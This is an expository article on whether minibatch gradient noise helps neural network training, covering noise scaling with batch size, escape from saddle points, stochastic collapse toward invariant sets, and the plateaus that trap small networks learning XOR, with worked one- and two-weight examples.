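# Do Gradient Noise, Data Shuffling and Dropout Find Good Minima? Evidence and the Theory of Implicit Regularisation

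## What is minibatch noise, and what counts as a good minimum?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training searches for weights that make its outputs match a set of examples. Most networks learn by some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the training program draws a small random batch of examples, calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the error on that batch, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Using small batches saves a great deal of computation. Researchers have also claimed that the randomness itself helps training escape poor solutions and reach ones that work on new data. They make similar claims for shuffling the data and for dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step.

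Whether such claims hold depends on the properties of the noise and on what "good" means. We can show most of this with a model that has a single weight.

### Training a model with one weight

Let the model multiply its input x by a weight w, so that its output is wx. Each training example pairs an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ. The loss is a number that measures the error, here half the squared difference:

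ℓᵢ(w) = (wxᵢ − yᵢ)² / 2

The training loss L(w) is the average of ℓᵢ(w) over all n examples. Its gradient is the slope L′(w), or, in a network with many weights, the list of slopes, one per weight. A positive slope means that raising w raises the loss, so training lowers w. Full-batch gradient descent (GD) does this with the slope of the whole training loss,

w ← w − η L′(w)

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. SGD uses the average slope over a batch of B randomly drawn examples instead:

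w ← w − (η/B) × (sum of ℓᵢ′(w) over the batch)

Gradient noise is the difference between the batch's slope and the full slope. An epoch is one pass through the training set. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, SGD makes 500 updates in an epoch, and GD makes one.

GD stops wherever L′(w) = 0, at a stationary point. For one weight, the curvature is the second derivative L″(w), and the stationary point is a minimum if the curvature is positive and a maximum if it is negative. In a network with many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, whose eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. Such a network can also have saddle points, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. At a bad local minimum, no nearby point has a lower training loss, but a lower loss is attainable elsewhere.

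Sharpness is the size of the Hessian at a point, and a flat minimum is one with low sharpness. Some researchers measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue and others by the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. With a single weight, both equal L″(w), but with two weights they can disagree. A minimum with eigenvalues 10 and 0 is sharper than one with eigenvalues 6 and 6 by the largest eigenvalue (10 against 6) but flatter by the trace (10 against 12).

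### How large the noise is

The slope of the loss on one randomly drawn example differs from the full slope by ℓᵢ′(w) − L′(w), which averages to zero over the training set and has variance C(w). With many weights, C is a covariance matrix, which also records how the noise in one weight varies with the noise in another.

A batch averages B such draws. If the draws are independent, averaging divides the variance by B, so the covariance of the batch gradient is C/B. The typical size of the noise therefore falls as 1/√B, and quadrupling the batch halves it. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives this for sampling with replacement, in which the same example can appear twice in a batch. If the batch contains no repeats, the variance is also multiplied by 1 − (B − 1)/(n − 1), a correction that *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity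 in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) takes from survey sampling. For a batch of 128 out of 50,000 examples, this removes about 0.25% of the variance. For B = n it removes all of it, because the batch is then the whole training set.

The formula C/B says nothing about how C changes from place to place, and that turns out to matter more than the batch size.

### Noise that lasts and noise that vanishes

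Suppose the training set holds two examples that contradict each other: input 1 with target 1, and input 1 with target −1. Their losses are (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2, and the training loss is (w² + 1)/2. The best weight is w = 0, with a loss of ½. There the two slopes are −1 and +1. They cancel, and GD stays where it is. SGD with a batch of one does not. Whichever example it draws, the weight moves by exactly η, up or down. In fact the noise is ±1 at every value of w, so C = 1 everywhere, and the update is

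w ← (1 − η)w ± η

Bach (2026), in *Asymptotic analyses of stochastic gradient descent*, solves the general case of a quadratic loss with noise of constant strength. The starting point's influence on the average position decays exactly as in GD, while the scatter around that average grows to a fixed size. In the example, the variance of the scatter settles at η/(2 − η). With η = 0.1 and a start at w = 2, the average after 50 steps is about 0.01, while the standard deviation is 0.23. Only a smaller learning rate or a larger batch will reduce this scatter, not more training.

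If the inputs are instead 1 and 3 and both targets are 0, the losses are w²/2 and 9w²/2, with slopes w and 9w. At w = 0 both slopes are zero, so it makes no difference which example SGD draws. Away from 0 the noise is ±4w, with variance 16w², so it shrinks as w approaches 0. A one-example step at η = 0.1 multiplies the weight by 0.9 or 0.1, so every run converges to w = 0 with the learning rate held fixed. A rate above 2/9 would make steps on the second example overshoot 0 and land farther from it.

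The two cases differ because the model can interpolate the second data set, meaning fit every training example exactly, but not the first. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021) give the general argument in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*. A loss such as squared error is never negative, so if the average loss is zero, every example's loss is zero. Each example's loss is then at its minimum and has zero slope, so sampling adds no noise. They find that when the labels contain random errors that the model cannot fit, the weights keep fluctuating, with a variance of about ησ²/(2B) for small η and large B, where σ² is the variance of the label errors. The contradictory pair above fits this formula with σ² = 1.

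Much of the older theory assumed the lasting kind of noise, usually with a single upper limit that applied at every setting of the weights. Under this assumption, training at a constant learning rate brings the loss down only to a floor, whose height is proportional to η. Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part I*, assumes instead that the variance of the noise is at most proportional to the loss, as in the second example, where it equals 6.4 times the loss. He proves that SGD with a constant learning rate then converges to a global minimum on suitably well-behaved loss surfaces, and remarks that it behaves more like GD than like SGD with classical noise.

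Practical training often falls between these two cases. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, approaches zero but never reaches it, so the noise can become very small without vanishing. Ziyin and colleagues show that a penalty on large weights also creates noise, because it pulls the solution away from the point where all the examples agree. Adding a random error to the target at every step restores lasting noise. According to *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), ordinary minibatch SGD stays stuck at any poor solution with zero training error, while SGD with such label noise moves away from it.

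### Why people quote the learning rate over the batch size

Write the SGD update as a GD step plus a random kick. The kick is the learning rate times the gradient noise, so its variance is η²C/B. A smaller learning rate makes the kicks smaller, but training then needs more steps to cover the same ground, roughly in proportion to 1/η. Independent kicks add their variances, so over a stretch of 1/η steps the total is

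(1/η) × η²C/B = (η/B) × C

The ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, therefore sets how much noise accompanies a given amount of progress. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call it the temperature, by analogy with the random motion of particles. If training depends mainly on this ratio, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate should change little.

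The contradictory pair allows a check. With batches drawn with replacement, the long-run variance of the weight is η/(B(2 − η)). Here are four settings with the same ratio:

| Learning rate η | Batch size B | η/B | Long-run variance of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.053 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| 1.6 | 16 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The ratio is a good guide while the learning rate is small and a poor one as η approaches 2, where GD becomes unstable on this loss. Smith and colleagues assume in their derivation that the examples' gradients are independent draws from a distribution without very heavy tails, that the batch is large but much smaller than the training set, and that the learning rate is far below the stability limit. They also saw the ratio fail as a guide when training a common type of image classifier with plain SGD, where the best learning rate grew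 in proportion to the batch size up to a batch of about 512 and then stopped growing.

A second limitation, which applies at any step size, is that the ratio η/B multiplies C, and C can be anything. In the example with vanishing noise, there is no noise at w = 0 whatever the value of η/B. In a large network, C also differs by direction. The model in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) gives each direction its own curvature and noise variance, so a larger batch improves the signal-to-noise ratio much more in some directions than in others. A single "noise level" for a whole network is therefore a simplification, but a useful one. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) reports that networks trained with the same ratio behaved approximately alike across a range of models and data sets.

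### Three meanings of "good"

In its simplest sense, the claim that noise finds good minima means that noise helps training reach a low loss, by moving it away from a bad local minimum or a saddle point where it would otherwise have stopped or stalled. A minimum is good in this sense if its loss is the lowest attainable, which need not be zero. For the contradictory pair, the lowest loss is ½, at w = 0.

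"Good" may also refer to a choice among solutions with equal training loss. Suppose a model has two inputs and two weights, with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a single training example with inputs (1, 1) and target 1. Any weights that add up to 1 fit it exactly, so the solutions form a line. Each training example imposes an equation on the weights, and when there are more unknowns than equations, a solution that exists is usually one of infinitely many. Wojtowytsch gives a version of a theorem by Cooper that makes this precise for networks. Suppose there are m weights, n examples and k outputs per example, with m larger than nk, and the network is smooth in its weights and flexible enough to fit any targets. Then for almost every set of targets, the zero-loss solutions form a surface of dimension m − nk. For a network with a million weights, 50,000 examples and ten outputs, that surface would have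 500,000 dimensions.

Explicit regularisation, a penalty written into the loss, is one way to determine which of these solutions training reaches. Adding 0.05(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss of the two-weight model leaves a single best solution, with both weights at about 0.476, which fits the example slightly less than perfectly. But GD also favours one solution without any penalty. Started from (0, 0), it always moves both weights by the same amount, because both slopes are the same, and it ends at (½, ½), the exact solution nearest to the start. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that, for linear regression in general, gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps converges to the zero-loss solution closest to where it began. This is implicit regularisation, or implicit bias, a tendency to reach some solutions over others that comes from the training procedure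 and not from a penalty in the loss. The example had no noise, so a bias in the outcome of training is not by itself evidence that noise caused it.

The remaining sense of "good" is generalisation, meaning performance on examples not used in training. For the new input (1, 0), the two-weight model outputs w₁, which is 0.5 at (½, ½), the solution GD reached. That is correct if the true rule is to average the inputs, but if the true rule is to copy the first input, the output should be 1 and the solution is a bad one. Vardi notes that in networks with more weights than examples, most solutions that fit the training data generalise poorly, yet training tends to reach ones that generalise well. This is why implicit regularisation attracts so much attention, though it is less clear how much it explains. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as widely believed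 to be essential, but adds that rigorous analysis is mostly confined to simple settings, such as shallow or linear networks trained without sampling noise.

Lower training loss does not guarantee better generalisation in practice either. Smith and colleagues trained the same image classifier for the same number of updates at different batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each. A batch size of 16,384 gave a training loss of 0.019 and a test accuracy of 92.5%, while a batch size of 2,048 gave a higher training loss of 0.058 but a better test accuracy of 94.9%.

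### Where the belief came from

The researchers who popularised backpropagation, the method for computing a network's gradients layer by layer, attributed little to noise. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams treated updating after each example as a small departure from true gradient descent, negligible if the learning rate was low enough. For *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), they summed the gradient over all the examples before each update, so those experiments had no sampling noise. They still found that networks very rarely got stuck in poor local minima. They explained that extra connections add dimensions to the space of weights, and that these dimensions provide paths around the barriers.

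Bottou (1991), in *Stochastic Gradient Learning in Neural Networks*, described SGD as faster than full-batch descent, more reliable and "less prone to reach bad local minima". He compared it to simulated annealing, a search method that makes random moves at a slowly falling temperature and so can climb out of shallow dips, but he called his argument for the comparison non-rigorous. He also noted that SGD cannot leave a point where the loss of every single example has zero slope. This limits the analogy, because annealing keeps making random moves wherever it is, while gradient noise can vanish, as in the second example.

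A year later Orr and Leen called it "widely recognized" that noise in the updates can move a network out of poor local minima. Finnoff, in *Diffusion Approximations for the Constant Learning Rate Backpropagation Algorithm*, called the same idea neural network "folklore" and tried to support it. He proved that SGD and GD follow the same path as the learning rate goes to zero, and that at a small learning rate SGD behaves like GD plus a random diffusion, which lets it escape from shallow minima. He then trained a network with ten hidden units on data from four different sources, three runs each, and reported that GD got stuck on three of the four. This evidence is weak, partly because his plots count epochs. SGD updates the weights once per example and GD only once per epoch, so a GD run that was merely slow could have looked stuck.

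Opinions on gradient noise have always differed. *Online vs Batch for Non-Linear Networks*, a set of course notes, lists noise as both an advantage, because it can help on complicated loss surfaces, and a disadvantage, because it keeps the weights bouncing around near the minimum. In *The General Inefficiency of Batch Training for Gradient Descent Learning*, Wilson and Martinez (2002) argued against the belief that full-batch training is more "correct" because it follows the true gradient. They based their own case for SGD on speed.

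The claim about generalisation has a separate history, which Smith and colleagues trace to a 1993 chapter by Heskes and Kappen and to *Efficient Backprop* (1998), practical advice by Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues. They credit its revival to Keskar and co-authors, who showed in 2016 that test accuracy often falls when the batch grows and the learning rate stays the same. Many researchers have since held both beliefs. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* (Wojtowytsch, 2021) reports that noise is believed to help SGD escape from saddle points and local minima with high loss, and also to select flat minima from among the many that a large network has.

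## Does noise free training from saddle points?

Two weights, x and y, are enough to show what a saddle point does to training. Let the loss be

L(x, y) = (x² − y²)/2

The function f(x, y) = (x² − y²)/2 curves upwards along x and downwards along y, so it has a saddle point at (0, 0). Its slopes are x and −y, so a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies x by (1 − η) and y by (1 + η). With η = 0.1, a run that starts at y = 10⁻¹⁰ takes about 242 steps to reach y = 1. If a random nudge first moves y to 10⁻³, the run takes about 73 steps. A run that starts at exactly y = 0 stays on the line y = 0 and converges to the saddle.

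So this saddle traps GD permanently only if GD starts exactly on the line y = 0. From any other start, noise only saves time, and usually not much, because starting ten times closer to the line adds just 24 steps. A saddle is a serious problem when something brings the weights extremely close to that line.

### How far GD gets without noise

A strict saddle is a stationary point where the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, so the loss curves downwards in some direction. Most local maxima also meet this definition. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) that GD from a random start has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle. Their theorem requires a loss with continuous second derivatives, a gradient that changes by at most M per unit of distance, a learning rate below 1/M, and a start drawn from a continuous distribution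 such as a Gaussian.

In the two-weight example the proof is easy, because the starts that lead to the saddle form a line, and a line has no area. Near a more complicated saddle, the line becomes a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space of weights. Starts farther away may land on that surface after several steps, but they have zero volume too. This is because a GD step with a learning rate below 1/M is smooth and one-to-one, so running it backwards cannot turn a set without volume into a set with volume. If all the saddles are strict and isolated, a run from a random start that converges will, with probability one, end at a local minimum, though possibly a bad one.

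*Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) extends the guarantee to GD that picks its step size by trial. It gives x³ as an example of how GD can get stuck when a saddle is not strict. At x = 0, both the slope and the curvature are zero. GD from a small positive x creeps towards 0 and stops there, although the loss is lower for negative x.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long GD takes. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth loss on which GD passes close to d saddles in turn, where d is the number of weights. From ordinary random starts, the total time grows exponentially with d, because the weight GD needs to leave the second saddle shrinks while GD is still leaving the first.

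As a made-up example, suppose each weight shrinks by 20% a step until its turn comes, then grows by 10% a step. Without the shrinking, it would reach full size in 50 steps. The first saddle takes 50 steps. By then the second weight has shrunk by a factor of 70,000, so the second saddle takes 167 steps, the third 558 and the tenth about 2.6 million. A nudge that reset each weight to 10⁻³ when its turn came would limit every wait to about 73 steps. Du and colleagues prove that GD with occasional random nudges needs only polynomial time on their loss.

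Escaping saddle points efficiently does not always require randomness. *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2* (Zuo, 2020) concluded that it does, after finding an exponential delay with only two weights. But *Saddle Point Evasion via Curvature-Regularized Gradient Dynamics* (2026) describes a noise-free method that adds a curvature term to the loss so that strict saddles are no longer stationary points. This term can create new stationary points with negative curvature, but if it is weak enough, these are saddles of the modified loss, and typical runs avoid them.

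### How much noise is enough

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, added a random vector of fixed length to every SGD update. They proved that training then gets close to a local minimum in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of weights. The proof assumes that every saddle is strict by some margin and that the gradient noise is bounded. They also note that the extra noise is unnecessary if sampling already produces enough noise in every direction.

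A little noise can free GD from saddle points quickly. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) ran ordinary GD and added a small random nudge only when the gradient was small and there had been no recent nudge. Up to logarithmic factors, this method escapes saddle points in no more time than GD needs just to find a point with a small gradient. They explain that the points from which GD gets stuck form a thin band around the saddle, so a random nudge rarely lands in it.

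The number of weights hardly matters because movement along the escape direction y grows exponentially, as in the two-weight example. With a million weights, a random nudge would typically put only about a thousandth of its length along y, but at 10% growth a step, GD makes up that factor of a thousand in about 72 steps. *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025) proves a similar escape for infinitesimal nudges. If two starts differ slightly along the escape direction, GD must lower the loss quickly from at least one of them.

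Ordinary SGD, however, has only its sampling noise, which isn't designed to push the weights off a saddle. In *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients*, Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2018) proved that this noise is enough to escape under one main condition. At every setting of the weights, the mean squared size of the batch gradient along the direction of most negative curvature must exceed some fixed positive number. They proved that this holds for half-space learning, where a single flat boundary separates two classes, and tested it in neural networks. Artificial noise spread evenly over d directions puts only 1/d of its variance along the escape direction, but the component of the sampling noise along that direction did not shrink as they made the networks wider or deeper.

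In *Sharp Analysis for Nonconvex SGD Escaping from Saddle Points*, Fang, Lin and Zhang (2019) showed that SGD needs about ε^−3.5 gradient computations to reach a point where the gradient is below a tolerance ε and no strongly negative curvature remains. Many researchers had conjectured that it needs ε^−4. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that means 10 million computations instead of 100 million. These are worst-case limits, so they are a poor guide to how long a particular network takes to train.

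Their result needs "dispersive" noise, which has at most a one-in-four chance of landing in any sufficiently thin band, whatever the band's orientation. Gaussian noise is dispersive, but minibatch noise is not when a network has more weights than training examples. The gradients of n examples can differ from one another in at most n − 1 directions, so some directions have no noise. Daneshmand and colleagues' condition is easier to meet because it concerns only the escape direction.

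Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) extends Fang and colleagues' argument to losses that break the usual limits on curvature, though it still adds noise to the updates. The analyses so far also assume independent batches. Beneventano (2023) argues in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* that random reshuffling may escape saddle points faster. None of these results helps if the noise along the escape direction vanishes at the saddle.

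### When noise pulls the weights in

In *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023) distinguish saddles where gradient noise persists from saddles where it vanishes because every example's slope is zero along the relevant directions. In a small network, SGD began to leave the first kind immediately but the second kind only after a long delay. It may never leave the second kind.

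A model with one weight w and two examples, with losses −17w²/2 and 7w²/2, has an average training loss of −5w²/2, which has a maximum at w = 0. With η = 0.1, the first example multiplies w by 2.7 and the second multiplies it by 0.3. GD multiplies w by the average factor, 1.5, and leaves the maximum quickly. SGD with a batch of one draws each example about half the time. One draw of each multiplies w by 2.7 × 0.3 = 0.81, a typical factor of 0.9 per step, so w tends to shrink back toward the maximum.

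After 100 steps, the average of w over many runs is 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, times its starting value, but the typical run is at 0.00003 times its starting value. A few runs with many lucky draws produce this average. The chance that a run is farther from 0 than where it began is about 18% after 100 steps and 0.1% after 1,000. Judging by the average, one would therefore wrongly conclude that runs escape, when over time almost none do.

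For one weight w, Ziyin and colleagues show that SGD converges to 0 in probability if and only if the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the example that SGD draws. This average is the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run growth rate of log|w|. In the example it is negative for learning rates between about 0.084 and 0.178. At η = 0.05 the factors are 1.85 and 0.65, their geometric mean is 1.10, and SGD escapes. Above 0.178 it also escapes, but only because its steps overshoot so far that training is unstable. According to *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), the sign of the exponent also determines whether SGD stays near a typical global minimum.

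Geometric Brownian motion, a random process whose drift and noise are both proportional to its current value, gives a simpler condition:

dw = μw dt + ζw dB

Here μ is the growth rate, ζ the strength of the noise, and dB a random increment with mean 0 and variance dt. In a short time dt, w changes by the fraction u = μ dt + ζ dB, so log w changes by log(1 + u), which is about u − u²/2. The average of u is μ dt, and the average of u² is ζ² dt plus a much smaller term. On average, then, log w changes by

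(μ − ζ²/2) dt

The extra term exists because equal percentage gains and losses do not cancel. A 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the starting value. The random part of log w grows only as the square root of time, while the drift grows in proportion to time. So if μ is less than ζ²/2, log w goes to minus infinity and w goes to 0, even when μ is positive.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, use this to describe SGD near a point w = 0 where every example has zero slope. The slope of the training loss nearby is about L″(0)w, so μ = −L″(0). If the examples' curvatures have variance s², the variance of the gradient noise for one example is s²w², and so ζ² = ηs²/B. SGD is then attracted to w = 0 if

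L″(0) + ηs²/(2B) > 0

and repelled if the sum is negative. Attraction has a precise meaning: a run that starts close enough to w = 0 stays close with a probability as near to 1 as one likes. A minimum always satisfies the condition, while a saddle or maximum does so if the noise outweighs its downward curvature. In the example L″(0) = −5 and s² = 144, which puts the threshold at η = 0.069. The exact value is 0.084, and the gap comes from treating separate steps as continuous motion. With many weights, Chen and colleagues prove only that a similar condition is sufficient.

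Vanishing noise does not cause collapse by itself. *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) studies a method that updates one randomly chosen weight at a time, so its random choices have no effect at a stationary point. It still avoids strict saddles from almost every starting point, provided the saddles meet a non-degeneracy condition. On the loss (x² − y²)/2, each step either shrinks x or enlarges y, so no step moves y back towards the saddle. Collapse requires some examples to push the weight towards the saddle while others push it away.

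*SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) had already described several such cases. In one, the training loss was −w²/4 + w⁴/4, which has a maximum at 0 and minima at about ±0.71. At a learning rate of 0.8, the values of w from 2,000 runs gathered at the maximum. None settled at a minimum, even though many had started near one.

They also trained a network with one hidden neuron on a single input with two contradictory labels, −1 and 2. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weights reached the lowest loss, 2.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended at a saddle with loss 2.5. The Hessian there is zero, so the saddle is not strict.

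Even when SGD does not collapse, it can escape slowly. They construct losses where escape takes as long as one likes at any learning rate below 1. For a maximum with curvature −0.05 and examples with curvatures 1 and −1.1, SGD escapes fastest at a learning rate of about 0.045. A typical run then takes around 6,000 steps to move from 10⁻³ to 1 away from the maximum, about twice as long as GD at the same rate.

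These results do not contradict Ge and colleagues' theorem, because the noise here vanishes at the saddle and is unbounded far from it. They also do not show that SGD must collapse. In the first kind of example, SGD always escapes if the learning rate is small enough, because the effect of the noise shrinks faster than that of the slope as the learning rate falls. Ziyin and colleagues describe their constructions as toy examples far from practice.

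### Collapse in trained networks

Real networks contain many places where this kind of noise occurs. Chen and colleagues call a set of weight settings invariant if SGD can never leave it once inside, whatever batches it draws. One example is the set where a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. If the neuron's activation function outputs 0 for input 0, the neuron's output is zero, so the loss has zero slope with respect to its outgoing weights. The slopes for its incoming weights and bias are also zero because they scale with the outgoing weights. A dead ReLU unit, which outputs zero on every training example, is stuck for a related reason.

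Two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights form another invariant set, because every batch changes both neurons in the same way. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has 200 sets of the first kind and 9,900 of the second. Ziyin and colleagues (2023) prove that, in a two-layer network whose activation function is smooth and roughly linear near zero, a point where a hidden neuron's weights are zero is either a local minimum or a saddle where the noise vanishes. Training usually starts close to such a point, because the initial weights are small and random.

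Chen and colleagues looked for collapse by training two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They replaced ReLU with a smoother activation function, GELU, because ReLU has extra symmetries that complicate the analysis. After training, several layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. They counted the independent neurons, treating neurons as identical if their weights differed by less than 10% and as vanished if their weights were below 10% of the layer's largest.

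Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. Changing the batch size had complicated effects, whereas a theory that depends on η/B would predict a simple trend. A higher learning rate also changes training in ways unrelated to noise, so the clusters are good evidence of collapse but weaker evidence that noise causes it.

Ziyin and colleagues varied the noise directly by training a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights on CIFAR-10 and replacing some of the labels with random ones at every step. With strong label noise and a high enough learning rate, many weights in the convolutional layers collapsed to zero. When the noise was strong, test accuracy was highest at settings close to those where the collapse began.

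Chen and colleagues use two linear networks to explain why collapse might help. A "teacher" network generates data with errors added to its outputs, and a "student" network learns from them. The relation between inputs and outputs splits into independent patterns, each with a strength p. Strong patterns come mostly from the teacher and weak ones mostly from the errors. For each pattern the student has, in effect, one weight w with loss (w² − p)²/4, and its maximum at w = 0 has curvature −p. If the gradient noise has amplitude v, SGD collapses to w = 0 whenever p < ηv²/2. With ηv² = 1, the student learns a pattern of strength 2 and ignores one of strength 0.2, so it avoids fitting most of the errors.

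This could also explain why a long period at a high learning rate, followed by a cut, often improves test accuracy. A tenfold cut lowers the threshold in the example from 0.5 to 0.05, so the weaker pattern becomes learnable. But its weight shrinks throughout the first period, so after a long one it is tiny and takes a long time to grow back.

Chen and colleagues tested this on their image classifiers, whose training loss and test accuracy had levelled off after 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Waiting longer before cutting the rate to 0.01 gave higher final accuracy and fewer independent neurons, averaged over eight runs. These results fit the account, although the experiment does not rule out other effects of the longer period at the higher rate. The threshold also sorts patterns only by strength, so a student would lose a real but weak pattern along with the errors.

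Collapse can therefore help or hurt, depending on the solution SGD would otherwise reach. In a one-neuron network with two minima and a saddle at zero, Ziyin and colleagues found that a higher learning rate moved SGD from either minimum to the saddle. The saddle generalised much better than one minimum and slightly worse than the other. They also suspect that collapse makes it hard to start training large networks. Transformers, the networks behind language models, usually need a learning rate that begins small and rises slowly. If it starts high, they often get stuck early in a state that uses little of their capacity.

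## Why do small networks get stuck on XOR?

XOR ("exclusive or") has only four training examples, but small networks often fail to learn it. Each of the two inputs is 0 or 1, and the target is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match.

A model without hidden units can't solve XOR. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and answers 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. It must answer 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive, which makes their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, positive. It must answer 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so b and w₁ + w₂ + b must both be zero or less. But these also add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which would then have to be both positive and not positive.

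Two hidden units are enough. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Let the first hidden unit compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the second ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and let the network output the first minus twice the second:

| Input | First unit | Second unit | Output | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

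Early researchers mostly used the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. *Learning XOR* (Bland, 1998) gives a solution for units that switch sharply from 0 to 1. One hidden unit is on unless both inputs are 1, the other is on if at least one input is 1, and the output unit is on if both hidden units are. With the same weights, a sigmoid network outputs between 0.42 and 0.44 for all four inputs, too narrow a range to be useful. Multiplying every weight by 100 makes the outputs almost exactly right. A sigmoid reaches 0 or 1 only in the limit, so a perfect fit would need infinite weights.

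### Local minima or plateaus?

Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, and only two runs failed. Both used a network with two hidden units and no direct links from the inputs to the output. In both, the network ended up right on (0, 0) and (1, 0) but output 0.5 for the other two inputs. After 6,587 passes through the examples at a learning rate of 0.25, further training only made the weights larger. A rate of 0.5 or more avoided the problem.

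The state in which small networks get stuck on XOR has been called a local minimum, and in 1991 Lisboa and Perantonis claimed to have found all the stationary points of the problem, including several kinds of bad local minimum. Later proofs contradicted them. Hamey (1998), in *XOR has no local minima*, studied the routes by which training might leave a supposed minimum and proved that XOR has no local minima. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1996), in *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network Has Only Global Minima*, had already proved that all stationary points with non-zero error are saddles in a network with one hidden unit and direct links from inputs to output.

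*The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network* (1999) proved that the usual network with two hidden units has whole regions of local minima, but also that a path of strictly decreasing error leads from every finite setting of the weights to zero error. Both can be true because the minima occur only at infinite weights, as Fukumizu and Amari (1999) explain in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*.

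A made-up loss with one weight shows what this means:

L(w) = 0.5 + e^(−w)

The loss keeps falling towards 0.5 as w grows, so no finite w is a minimum. The loss has a minimum only if we count w = ∞ as a point. The XOR surface also depends on other weights, and at any finite w some combination of them leads down to zero loss.

Bland reached a similar conclusion by numerical search. A single unit that switches sharply can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs, so a network of three such units has 14³ = 2,744 combinations. He trained from one setting of the weights for each combination, and 85% of the runs failed. He then searched from every point where training had stopped and always found a path to a solution along which the error never rose. He concluded that the error surface has exactly sixteen minima, all of them solutions. These are two different solutions in eight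 versions each, because swapping the hidden units or reversing the sign of either one gives an equivalent network.

The search could have stepped over a ridge, so this isn't a proof, though Bland thought his steps were small enough to rule that out. He chose the starting points to cover every combination, including many that ordinary random weights would rarely produce, so the 85% is not a typical failure rate.

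Bland's definition of a local minimum allows for values that the loss approaches only at infinity, but he rejected a candidate whenever he found a downhill path from a finite point near it. He and the provers therefore agree about the loss surface at finite weights. They differ mostly on whether a limit at infinity counts as a minimum. Lisboa and Perantonis also used targets of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1, which changes the surface.

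The difference matters little when a run has a limited number of steps. On the made-up loss, GD with a learning rate of 0.25, started at w = 0, reaches about w = 7.4 after 6,587 steps, where the loss is 0.5006. Ten times as many steps would bring w only to about 9.7. A long stretch of almost constant loss like this is a plateau, and it can't be told from a minimum by the loss curve alone. In one of Bland's tests, the squared error, summed over the four examples, was still above 0.5 after 100,000 updates, although downhill paths led from there to two different solutions.

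Sigmoid networks have plateaus because the slope of a sigmoid, σ(1 − σ), falls from 0.25 at an input of 0 to 0.000045 at an input of 10. A hidden unit with a large input, called a saturated unit, therefore receives almost no gradient. Bland describes two typical failures. In one, the weights are on a nearly flat region that slopes gently outwards, so training keeps enlarging them while the error falls more and more slowly, and the direction towards a solution is almost perpendicular to the slope. In the other, the weights are in a trench with steep walls and a nearly flat floor.

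Limited precision can trap training on a plateau. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid with an input of 18 rounds to exactly 1, so its computed slope is zero. In 64-bit arithmetic the slope is still about 0.000000015. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers note that their result explains why experiments with higher precision find fewer "local minima".

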